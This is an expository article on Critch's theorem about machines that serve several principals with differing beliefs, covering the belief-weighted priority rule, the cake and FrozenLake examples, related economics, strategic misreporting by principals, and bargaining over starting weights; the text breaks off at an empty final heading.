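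Every lottery comes with its probabilities, so everyone who ranks it uses the same ones. Critch told Filan that Harsanyi's theorem depends on these shared beliefs without stating them as an assumption. Economists had already studied what happens when beliefs differ. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) credits Philippe Mongin with showing in 1995 that the theorem then breaks down. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) cites work on the problem from as early as 1979, and summarises it as showing that utilitarian rules can satisfy the Pareto principle, Harsanyi's third condition, only when everyone has the same prior.

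Critch asked how a machine should act for people with different beliefs when it makes a series of decisions and observes the world in between. He thought nobody had answered this earlier because researchers who studied sequential decisions had little contact with those who studied disagreement.

### The model

Critch represents each principal's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent acting in a world it can only partly see. At each step, the machine receives an observation that depends on the world's current state, then takes an action that affects the next state. After a fixed number of steps, each principal assigns a utility to the whole sequence of states.

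The two POMDPs have the same actions, observations and number of steps. Everything else can differ: which states the principals think possible, how likely they think each state is to lead to another or to produce a given observation, and how much they value the results. Because the actions and observations match, any policy can be used in both POMDPs, and each principal can calculate the policy's expected utility from their own beliefs.

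The machine remembers everything it has observed and done. It can also pick a random number at the start and use it to choose between policies.

Critch also assumes that the policy and the principals' beliefs are common knowledge. Each principal knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. They can therefore take each other's opinions into account, yet they still disagree. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem rules this out for people who started with the same prior, so Critch's principals must have started with different priors.

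That seemed realistic to Critch, because people differ in their genes, culture and education. But he told Filan that common knowledge of a disagreement is very unrealistic. In his experience, people who keep talking about a persistent disagreement always uncover some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. His own theorem assumes common knowledge of the disagreement, and he proposed in the 2017 paper that later work should help principals reach it or find a way to do without it.

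### Deriving the rule

The proof has three steps, and Critch points out that it needs only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra.

The first step shows that every Pareto-optimal policy comes with a pair of weights. Plot each policy as a point on a graph, with principal 1's expected utility on the horizontal axis and principal 2's on the vertical axis, each by that principal's own beliefs. If the machine chooses at random between two policies at the start, the resulting point lies on the straight line between theirs. The points therefore fill a convex polygon, a shape without dents. For any point on the upper right edge of such a shape, there are weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, neither of them negative and with a sum of 1, for which that point maximises

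*w*₁*E*₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂*E*₂[*U*₂].

Here *E*₁ and *E*₂ are expected values under the beliefs of principals 1 and 2. Conversely, if both weights are positive, any policy that maximises this sum is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that was better for one principal and no worse for the other would increase the sum. If one weight is zero, a maximising policy is Pareto-optimal only in the weaker sense, allowed by Critch's definition, that no other policy is better for both principals.

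Critch next interprets the weights as probabilities in an imaginary world where a coin is flipped and the machine never sees the result. With probability *w*₁ the coin lands on 1, in which case the world works as principal 1 believes and the machine's goal is *U*₁. With probability *w*₂ it lands on 2, in which case the world works as principal 2 believes and the goal is *U*₂. A policy's expected payoff in this imaginary world equals the weighted sum above, so a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two principals when it is best for a single agent in that world.

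The last step applies standard single-agent theory. By Bellman's principle of optimality, a policy is best overall if it makes the best choice in every situation, assuming it will also choose well later. In the imaginary world, the best choice depends on how the coin probably landed, which the machine infers from its observations. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on 1 is proportional to *w*₁ times the probability principal 1 assigned to those observations.

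Let *h* be the history of everything the machine has observed and done so far. Write *P*₁(*h*) for the probability that principal 1 gave to the observations in *h*, taking the machine's own actions as given, and *P*₂(*h*) for principal 2's probability. At each step, the machine must choose the action *a* (or a random choice among actions) that maximises

*w*₁ · *P*₁(*h*) · *E*₁[*U*₁ | *h*, *a*] + *w*₂ · *P*₂(*h*) · *E*₂[*U*₂ | *h*, *a*].

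*E*₁[*U*₁ | *h*, *a*] is the utility that principal 1 would expect after history *h* if the machine took action *a* and then followed the rest of its policy. The rule is recursive because it also applies to the rest of the policy, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards.

A principal's priority weight is the number that multiplies that principal's expected utility, *w*₁*P*₁(*h*) or *w*₂*P*₂(*h*). After every observation, the machine multiplies each priority weight by the probability that the principal gave to that observation, so the principal who predicts better gains influence over both what the machine tries to achieve and what it expects to happen. If the principals have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and the machine follows Harsanyi's rule.

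This doesn't contradict Mongin, whose result is about groups with a single set of beliefs and a separate utility function. In the imaginary world, beliefs and utility are linked because the coin determines both how the world works and what is worth pursuing. Critch admits that the coin is a fiction and that many people would call it a mistake to mix facts and values like this. But he suggests that it could explain a common intuition. If a person's outlook were such a mixture, learning about the world would also change the person's goals, which might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

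### Alice, Bob and the cake

Critch illustrates the rule with two principals, Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to one of them or split it evenly. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. They disagree only about what the robot's sensors will show. Alice thinks the cake will look red with probability 90% and green with probability 10%, and Bob thinks the reverse.

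Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob, going by his own beliefs, also expects 27. An even split would give each of them 20, so both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because its score for each option doesn't depend on the colour. Let *r* be Alice's weight and 1 − *r* Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20*r* + 20(1 − *r*), which is always 20.

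| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

If Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could still use the colour to break the tie, choosing one when the cake looks red and the other when it looks green. But Alice would never get more than half the cake, so she would expect at most 20. Likewise, Bob would expect at most 20 if Alice's weight were 2/3. Whatever the fixed weight, at least one of them expects no more than 20.

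Under Critch's rule, the weights can cross these cut-offs. If both principals start with a weight of ½ and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is above the 2/3 cut-off, so she gets the whole cake.

The difference can determine whether the principals share a robot at all. Suppose each would expect 25 from having their own robot. Every robot with fixed weights leaves at least one of them expecting less than 25, so they would not agree to share one, but both would accept the bet.

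Alice and Bob would not bet if their disagreement were smaller. If Alice gave red a probability of only 60% and Bob 40%, each would expect 0.6 × 30 = 18 from the bet, less than the 20 they would get from an even split. Under the rule, the robot would also split the cake, whatever its colour, because with equal starting weights Alice has 60% of the total weight after red and 40% after green, both between the cut-offs.

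The weights can become very unequal as the machine keeps running. Suppose Alice and Bob again hold the 90% and 10% beliefs, and the robot divides a series of cakes whose colours both consider independent. After two red cakes, weights that started equal have moved to 0.9 × 0.9 against 0.1 × 0.1, or 81 to 1. If the third cake is green, as Bob predicted, the ratio falls only to 9 to 1, and Alice gets that cake too. Bob agreed to this in advance because he was confident that most cakes would be green.

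A Pareto-optimal policy must make every bet of this kind that both principals would accept, because leaving one out would miss an improvement for both. Such a policy is not necessarily wise or fair, and Critch told Filan that he doesn't recommend it as it stands, partly because the principals may agree only because one of them is mistaken.

### Contracts and shared products

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, gave a shorter proof of the same result, explicitly using Bellman's principle and Bayes' rule. They replaced "players" with "principals" and stated that the theorem also holds for more than two principals. In their version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of the cake itself rather than how the sensors will show it. Neither cares about the colour, and it would not affect what either would do alone, so it matters to the robot only because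 they disagree about it.

They compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year may not affect any important decision the two people make, but whoever settles the bet needs to know it to decide who gets the money.

Critch and Russell apply the same idea to contracts. A Pareto-optimal contract between people with different beliefs tends to contain hidden bets. They suggest that making these bets explicit could produce more attractive contracts and more successful negotiations, as long as both sides keep to the contract after the bets are settled. This is a serious condition, because whoever loses a bet has a reason to back out.

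Critch and Russell also describe products that people might share if machines could approximate Pareto-optimal policies. A team could jointly control its office assistant software, a family could run a group of household robots, and several companies or nations could share a security system. In practice, the principals would usually still be present while the machine ran, and might have some control over it. The theorem instead has them choose a policy at the start and then do nothing. They left ongoing control by the principals for later work, along with bargaining between principals who can partly detect each other's intentions.

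### Testing the rule on a frozen lake

Desai and Critch, again with Russell, named the framework negotiable reinforcement learning and built a small agent that follows the rule. In their 2018 paper, they tested the agent in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent moves across a grid towards a goal. The modified grid has goals labelled 1 and 2.

Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't aim for. The agent's starting weights serve as its initial probabilities of being in each principal's world. The researchers calculated its policy with point-based value iteration, which approximates the best policy using a sample of possible beliefs, in this case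 331.

The agent first ran in a world without slipping. It set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move multiplied principal 2's priority weight by 0.8 and left principal 1's unchanged, since principal 1 had been certain that the move would work. After eight successes, principal 2's weight had fallen to about 17% of its starting value (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). At frame 9 the agent turned downwards and headed for goal 1.

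In the slippery world, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had assigned this failure zero probability, so principal 1's priority weight fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A principal who is certain of something can therefore lose all influence over the machine after a single contrary observation.

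Desai and Critch also examined whether the losing principal would be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point on the agent's path, they simulated the rest of the path 100 times in the world that the loser believed in, and averaged the reward. In the world without slipping, principal 2 still expected a good chance of success until frame 9, when the expected reward dropped sharply. In the slippery world, principal 1 lost hope immediately. The simulations show when a losing principal would want to leave, but the agent cannot keep that principal in the agreement.

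The conference's reviewers of Desai and Critch's paper liked the idea but found the experiment limited. Reviewers pointed out that the theorem is about worlds the machine can only partly see, whereas the agent in the experiment could see the whole state of its small grid. One objected to the name "reinforcement learning", since the agent calculates its policy from models it already has instead of learning from rewards. Another doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, because they often prefer a fairer result. The experiment is best read as an illustration, because the researchers built the agent to follow the rule and then observed that it did.

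### Six problems Critch left open

Critch ended the 2017 paper with six problems, in what he considered increasing order of difficulty:

1. The theorem ignores the principals' disagreement points, so a Pareto-optimal policy may be worse for one of them than walking away.
2. The weights don't always determine how much each principal gets. Critch suggested changing the utility functions very slightly so that each pair of weights picks out a single result.
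3. Principals may want to trade information for control. If Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, she might accept a lower weight in exchange for learning about them.
4. People can't write down their utility functions precisely, and probably not their priors either. A machine would have to learn them, for example by cooperating with people who know that it is trying to find out what they want.
5. Principals may have reasons to misreport their beliefs, goals or alternatives.
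6. The model treats the machine as separate from its environment, which is wrong if others can copy or simulate the machine.

The cake example shows how the first two problems are connected. Suppose Alice starts with a weight of 9/11 and Bob with 2/11. If the cake looks red, Alice gets all of it. If it looks green, the priority weights become 1 to 2, so splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob have the same weighted value. If Bob gets the whole green cake, he and Alice each expect 27. If the robot splits it, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 and Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18. Both policies are Pareto-optimal and fit the same starting weights, so Critch's rule doesn't determine which one the robot follows. But if Bob could get 20 on his own, he would accept only the policy that gives him the whole green cake.

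The first problem is significant because Critch wanted rivals to prefer a shared machine to competing ones, and the theorem does not account for how well they would do by competing.

### Machines that others can copy or simulate

The sixth problem returns to programs that read each other's code. In a POMDP, the machine affects the world only through its actions. But someone with a copy of the machine can work out what it will do before it acts, and respond to that. Critch warned that "very strange cooperative equilibria" might then exist between copies of the machine, and cited his 2016 theorem on programs that cooperate by finding proofs.

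The model can't represent such an equilibrium. Suppose both principals want their shared machine to get a high payoff in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBotₖ, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. In a POMDP, the opponent's move is part of the state of the world, and each principal assigns cooperation a probability that does not depend on the machine's policy. Whatever that probability is, defecting gives the machine an expected payoff 1 higher than cooperating, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Both principals therefore prefer defection, and the machine defects whatever their priority weights are.

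FairBotₖ reads the machine's code, finds no proof that the machine cooperates, and defects as well, so the machine gets 1. A machine that always cooperated would have got 2, as long as FairBotₖ could search far enough to find the short proof that it cooperates. Both principals would have preferred that outcome, so the policy that is Pareto-optimal in the model is not Pareto-optimal when the opponent can read it.

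In the 2016 paper, Critch had described the same difficulty with two FairBots that run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time, so neither move can cause the other. No program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so neither program can get 3 by switching to D. Someone who considered only the effects of printing C or D would miss this and conclude that each program should switch.

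If one tried to repair the model by letting the opponent's move depend on the machine's policy, the proof of the recursion would no longer work. The proof relies on Bellman's principle, which lets the machine find the best action in one situation without considering what it would do in situations that never arise. But the move of an opponent that reads code may depend on what the machine would do in those situations. PrudentBot, for example, checks how its opponent would act against DefectBot, even though the opponent is playing against PrudentBot. Critch knew of no equivalent of Bellman's principle for machines that are part of their own environment, though he thought work on logical inductors might help.

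An opponent can cause trouble even with an inexact copy of an agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that the same problems arise with a very similar agent or a good enough simulation. It mentions the idea that an agent should treat an exact copy's choice as completely under its own control, and that this control should drop off sharply as the other agent becomes less similar. It also notes that someone who can predict an agent may manipulate it by choosing what information to share with it. Critch had a related worry that principals who share a machine might unknowingly agree on a policy that leaves the machine open to extortion by anyone who can predict its responses.

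He hoped that a better theory would also describe the principals while they negotiate, since they too try to predict each other. In the 2020 interview with Filan, he called the lack of such a theory a major shortcoming of the framework and gave another reason to want one. People and computers can change their beliefs just by thinking, but the principals in his model change theirs only after a new observation. By then, a few people from different research groups had told him they were interested in the work, but no group had taken it up.

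## Objections to the belief-weighted policy and later work on several principals

### Precedents in the economics of risk sharing

Part of Critch's rule was already known when he published it, and economists had been studying groups with differing beliefs for about half a century. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, considered groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff, where members may differ in their risk tolerance and in the probabilities they assign. He asked when such a group acts like one person with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected his main result by showing that when beliefs differ, linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a group to act this way.

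The closest precedent is work on whether markets favour traders with accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied which consumers survive in the long run under a Pareto-optimal allocation. A companion draft, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, sets out the mathematics for a simple economy in which each trader *i* judges the future by their own beliefs. In any Pareto-optimal allocation where every trader counts for something, this product is the same for all of them after every history *h*:

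λᵢ · βᵢᵗ · *p*ᵢ(*h*) · *u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ).

Here λᵢ is the trader's fixed weight, *p*ᵢ(*h*) is the probability the trader gave to the history, and *u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ) is how much the trader values a little more consumption. The discount factor βᵢ measures patience, and *t* is the date. If the product were larger for one trader than for another, moving some consumption to that trader would increase the weighted sum of expected utilities. If we ignore the discount factor, λᵢ*p*ᵢ(*h*) is Critch's priority weight.

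If all traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, their shares of total wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities would. Blume and Easley conclude that "The market is a Bayesian learner." Suppose Alice and Bob traded claims on the colour of the next cake in such a market, starting with equal wealth. A claim that pays 1 if the cake is red would first cost 0.5, the average of their beliefs. After one red cake, Alice would have 90% of the wealth and the price would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

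Logarithmic utility also makes the result less extreme. In Critch's example, Alice gets the whole cake once she has more than two thirds of the total priority weight. If she and Bob had logarithmic utility for cake, the best division would give each a share proportional to their weight, so Alice would get 90% of a red cake and Bob 10%.

Blume and Easley also define a survival index for each trader, which is the logarithm of the trader's discount factor minus the distance between the trader's beliefs and the true probabilities. They show that in the long run, any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero. The result assumes that total consumption stays within bounds and that the value a trader places on extra consumption grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero.

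When principals are equally patient, only the distance of their beliefs from the truth matters. Suppose that 70% of cakes are really red. Alice's estimate of 90% and Bob's of 10% are both wrong, but Alice's is closer. After seven red cakes and three green ones, priority weights that began equal would be 9⁴ (6,561) to 1 in Alice's favour. Bob would have almost no influence, and the robot would predict the next colour much as Alice does, overestimating the chance of red.

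Critch's rule covers situations that Blume and Easley's model leaves out. In the model, the only decision is who consumes how much, nobody can affect which state comes next, and each trader's total utility is the sum of separate utilities from each date.

Critch and Russell described the rule as novel and cited neither Wilson nor Blume and Easley. They had compared it with work on machines that pursue several objectives and found nobody there who had considered differing beliefs. Economists deserve the credit for the idea of multiplying a person's weight by the probability that person gave to events. Critch contributed a derivation of this kind of rule for a machine that acts.

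### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob each want the cake for themselves, and both want the robot to bet on its colour because Alice expects red and Bob expects green. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity, in which people rank two options the same way but for different reasons.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect the neighbour's goods and customs to replace a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring too little traffic to disturb their traditions. An international organisation will pay for construction if everyone agrees. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to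 build, because it can rely only on the people's own reasons, and these conflict.

The people Mongin describes are reflective and maximise expected utility, so he does not attribute their spurious agreement to irrationality. He also shows that such cases are common. In Savage's standard theory of decisions, two people who rank some pair of outcomes differently and assign different probabilities to events will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices.

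Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give an example with higher stakes than the cake, in which two gentlemen are about to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both prefer to fight. But their expected utilities under the true probability add up to −4, whatever that probability is.

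Economists have proposed several tests that such agreements fail. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count one option as better for a group only if two conditions hold:

- Everyone affected prefers it by their own beliefs.
- There is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it.

The second condition allows many deals between people who disagree. In one of their examples, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success and an investor thinks 30%. He puts in $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. Even by his estimate, his expected profit is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal spreads a risk she did not want to bear alone, and both would accept it whether they shared her belief or his.

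The cake bet fails the test against an even split. If Alice and Bob share a probability *q* that the cake is red, Alice expects 30*q* from the bet and Bob expects 30(1 − *q*). For both to expect more than the 20 each would get from splitting, *q* would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/3, which is impossible. If they both thought red and green were equally likely, each would expect 15 from the bet.

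Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) use a different test, which calls an allocation inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the people's beliefs. The cake bet fails this test too. If both accepted Alice's 90%, for example, Alice would expect 27 from the bet and Bob 3. The robot could do better for both by ignoring the colour, splitting the cake with probability 0.2 and otherwise giving it all to Alice. She would then expect 28 and Bob 4. Two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30, so a bet for the whole cake always has a lower expected total than splitting it.

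These tests also affect how one judges markets. Blume and Easley, who had earlier explained how markets reward accurate beliefs, were among the economists who later proposed a standard for judging when to restrict trade. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) used it in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* to compare unrestricted markets with ones that have borrowing limits or transaction costs.

#### A machine with averaged beliefs

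The duel paper suggests a different design for a shared machine. Gilboa and colleagues require society to follow unanimous judgements only about options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society must then use a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and, separately, a weighted average of their beliefs. With equal weights, the robot would give red a probability of 50%, value the bet at 30 and the split at 40, and split the cake. Observing more cakes would change its beliefs but not the weights on the utilities.

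Such a machine avoids spurious bets but gives up Pareto-optimality as judged by the principals' own beliefs. Mongin reports that most writers on this conflict would give up the Pareto principle and keep the requirement that society have consistent beliefs. Critch kept the Pareto principle and linked each principal's utility to that principal's beliefs.

Averaging beliefs can also go wrong when people have private information. Mongin gives the example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without showing each other. If both draw white, each assumes that the other probably drew black, and so thinks it unlikely that the total number of white balls drawn is even. An observer who hears both opinions can work out that both drew white, which makes the total two, but an average of their opinions would still treat an even total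 as unlikely. *Bayesian social aggregation* makes the related criticism that the condition in the duel paper can force society to endorse a preference that everyone would drop if they pooled what they knew.

Critch's assumption of common knowledge excludes the urn problem. Once the two people hear each other's opinions, each can make the same inference as the observer and agree with the observer. The bet on the cake is still possible under this assumption, because Alice and Bob disagree even though they know each other's beliefs.

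More recent proposals let society keep several possible beliefs instead of choosing one average. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* builds on a principle that requires society to respect agreement only where people's tastes don't conflict over the relevant outcomes. Under the original version of that principle, each belief society considers must be a weighted average of individuals' beliefs. The principle doesn't apply to the cake bet, because Alice and Bob want different people to get the cake.

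#### What people may sign

A defender of Critch's rule can reply that these tests are for an outside observer who decides what is good for a group, whereas the principals are making a contract. Alice signs because she expects 27, and nobody needs to certify that Bob is right as well. The critics partly agree. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from the democratic idea that whatever citizens decide unanimously should go ahead, and thinks spurious unanimity does not seriously threaten the latter. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society should not justify the duel by pointing to the gentlemen's agreement, not that the duel should not take place.

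This is a good reply for two adults dividing a cake, but it is weaker when a machine's decisions affect people who never agreed to its policy, such as the citizens of two nations that share a military system. It also gives no protection against overconfidence. If Alice and Bob each believed they had a 95% chance of winning the whole cake in a fight, each would expect 28.5 from fighting. No policy for the robot offers both of them that much, so they would reject every shared robot. Nations that are each confident of winning would choose to race for the same reason the gentlemen choose to fight.

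### Reasons to misreport

A shared machine has to find out what its principals believe and want, and they may gain by misleading it. Critch's 2017 paper gives the example of Alice exaggerating how well she could do without Bob so that he offers her a higher weight. She might also misstate her beliefs.

Suppose the robot starts with equal weights, Bob thinks the cake has a 10% chance of being red, and Alice thinks the chance is 60%. If she reports 60% and the cake is green, the weights become 0.4 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob, and Bob gets the whole cake. Alice gets the cake only if it is red, so her expected utility is 0.6 × 30 = 18. If she reports 50% instead, the weights after green are 0.5 and 0.9, which are just close enough for the robot to split the cake. She still gets the whole cake if it is red, so her expected utility rises to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Bob's expected utility, by his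 own beliefs, falls from 27 to 18.

Researchers at UC Berkeley studied the part of this problem that concerns preferences. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing at first what the person values, and learns by watching what the person does. Because the two share a goal, the person has a strong incentive to be informative. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020) extended the model to one robot that serves several people and maximises the sum of their rewards. Each person still cares only about their own reward, so they may no longer benefit from being honest. Critch joined the same group for a second paper that December, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020).

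#### Gibbard's theorem

Both papers start from a result about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s. A method of collective choice is straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that a method without randomness can be straightforward only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person choose. Randomness helps little, because a straightforward random method can only combine methods with two possible outcomes and methods in which one person picks from a set of lotteries.

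The theorem applies to demonstrations as well as votes, because a robot that watches people and then acts is also a method of collective choice. A person who cares little about the demonstration itself has an incentive to show whatever will make the robot act as that person wants.

In a common method of learning from demonstrations, the robot averages how often each feature appears across the demonstrations and looks for behaviour that matches those averages. Suppose a task has 40 steps and Bob wants the robot to spend 30 of them in one area, while Alice's demonstration spends 10 there. If Bob honestly demonstrates 30, the robot aims for 20. If he demonstrates 40, it aims for 25, which is closer to what he wants.

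Fickinger and colleagues tested such an attack on a small grid. A strategic person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person had similar tastes, but not when the other person valued something quite different. The December paper proves that a person can compute the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so computational difficulty does not protect against the attack.

Fickinger and colleagues compare this to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it unusually extreme messages. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive message has consequences for the sender.

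#### Making a lie expensive

People have less reason to mislead a robot when the demonstration is real work whose results affect them. The July paper studies this with a bandit game, in which each of several levers, or "arms", gives each person a fixed reward. People know their own rewards, but the robot sees only which arm a person pulls. After watching everyone, it chooses an arm for the whole group.

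Suppose the robot treats each person's most frequent choice as a vote. A person's favourite arm gives a reward of 0.6 and the second best gives 0.4. To disguise this preference, the person has to pull a worse arm at least half the time, and loses at least 0.2 with each such pull. Over seven pulls, that means at least four worse pulls and a total loss of at least 0.8. The robot's single choice afterwards can't be worth more than 0.6, so the person does better by being honest. In general, honesty is the best strategy if each person gets more than 2*C*/ε pulls, where *C* is an upper limit on the reward from the favourite arm and ε is a lower limit on the gap between it and the next best.

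Even a single demonstration can make honesty more rewarding than lying. Suppose three people vote on three options, with a random draw if there is a three-way tie, and each person's rewards from the options add up to 1. Alice's rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, there is a tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by lying. But if she also receives the reward of the option she votes for, honesty gives her 0.5 + 1/3, or about 0.83, and lying gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

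The December paper calculates that this reduces the share of possible preferences that create an incentive to lie from 1/3 to 1/9. The July paper gave the reduction as only 1/9, but working through the voting example confirms the December figures.

Honest demonstrations are still not enough to find the best option for a group. If three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another, the middle one has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. A robot that sees only each person's favourite will keep choosing options with a lower total.

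Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which an arm rewards a person only the first time that person chooses it. A person who prefers earlier rewards will choose the arms in order of preference, which reveals a complete ranking. The robot gives each arm points according to its places in these rankings. Half the time it picks an arm with probability proportional to its points, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. The worst-case ratio of the best possible total reward to the robot's expected total, which economists call distortion, grows roughly as √(*M* log *M*), where *M* is the number of arms.

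Losing reward by lying is a useful safeguard for a team's software or a household robot, which people use every day. It helps much less when the machine's later decisions matter far more than anything its principals do while it learns, because Gibbard's theorem then applies again. Two nations that share a powerful AI system would be in that position. In the December paper's grid experiment, the strategic person became honest only when the demonstration's direct rewards counted more than 100 times as much as the robot's behaviour.

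These games also leave out the conflicting beliefs in Critch's original problem. The people want different things, but the model contains only one account of how actions affect the world, so there are no differences in belief to report or bet on.

### Choosing the starting weights

Critch's rule specifies how a machine should change its principals' weights but not what the initial weights should be. Bargaining theory offers a way to choose them. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement point. The scale of a utility function doesn't matter, because doubling all of Bob's utilities doubles every product and so doesn't change which agreement has the largest one.

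If Alice and Bob both get 0 when they fail to agree, the bet on the cake's colour has the highest product of any policy, 27 × 27 = 729, compared with 20 × 20 = 400 for an even split. The principals could then give the robot any starting weights that lead it to carry out the bet, such as ½ each.

This answer also has the previous two problems. The 729 depends on beliefs that can't both be right. If the principals shared a belief of 50%, the bet's product would be 15 × 15 = 225, and the split would have a higher product. The answer also depends on what the principals say about their alternatives. If Bob persuaded Alice that he could get 25 on his own while she would get nothing, the bet's product would fall to 27 × 2 = 54. A policy that splits the cake if it is red and gives it all to Bob if it is green gives Alice 18 and Bob 29, for a product of 18 × 4 = 72. Nash's rule would then select this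 policy, and Alice would lose 9 because of a claim that may be false.

#### Threats and boundaries

A party can also make the other side's alternative to agreement worse. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree and get nothing otherwise. Nash's rule gives each $50. Now suppose Bob commits to sabotage if talks fail, which would cost Alice $40 and him $10. Agreement now earns them $100 and saves them $50, and Nash's rule divides this $150 gain equally. Alice ends up with −40 + 75 = $35 and Bob with −10 + 75 = $65. Bob gains $15 from a threat that he never carries out and would have no other reason to make.

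Critch, still at CHAI, returned to the choice of disagreement point in a 2022 series of online essays called *Boundaries*. He argued that utility theory lacks a concept for what separates one living system from another, such as a cell's membrane, a family's fence or a nation's border. He proposed using boundaries to define the disagreement point, so that bargaining starts from a situation in which the parties leave each other alone. Bob's sabotage would cross Alice's boundary, so it would not count, and they would again get $50 each. The proposal helps most when both sides already recognise the same boundaries, since two nations that dispute a border would have to settle that first.

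Alex Appel, who had worked on learning theory with MIRI research associate Vanessa Kosoy, addressed threats through the bargaining rule itself. Appel's ROSE value, also from 2022, is a way to divide the gains from cooperation, designed to stop a player from earning more merely by being able to hurt the others. Such a rule works from the players' options and payoffs, whereas boundaries require a judgement about which acts are intrusions.

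#### Geometric averages

In *Geometric Rationality*, another series of essays from 2022, Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, connected Nash's product to differing beliefs. A policy that maximises a product also maximises the geometric mean, in which the principals' weights are exponents. Garrabrant argued that this kind of averaging keeps a majority from taking complete control.

Suppose ten people contribute ten tokens each to a fund that must bet everything on whether a cake is red or green. Tokens on the right colour double and the rest are lost. Six people give red a probability of 90%, and four give it 10%. The average is 58%, so a fund that maximises its expected number of tokens puts all 100 on red. The four who expect green have no influence on the bet, and if they are right, the fund loses every token.

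A fund that maximises the expected logarithm of its tokens, and therefore their geometric mean, puts 58 on red and 42 on green. The split would be the same if all ten people divided their own tokens according to their own beliefs. If the cake is red, the fund has 116 tokens, 108 of them from the six people's bets. If it is green, the fund has 84, 72 of them from the four people's bets. The shares change in the same way as Critch's priority weights and the wealth of Blume and Easley's logarithmic traders.

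The geometric fund still rewards good predictions, but it limits how much anyone can lose on one bet. Critch's robot, by contrast, leaves Bob with nothing after a single red cake. A principal who fears that outcome could ask for a utility function that falls steeply near zero, and the same rule would then protect a minimum share. But the geometric average doesn't remove spurious agreement, because the two groups still bet against each other.

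### Preferences without beliefs

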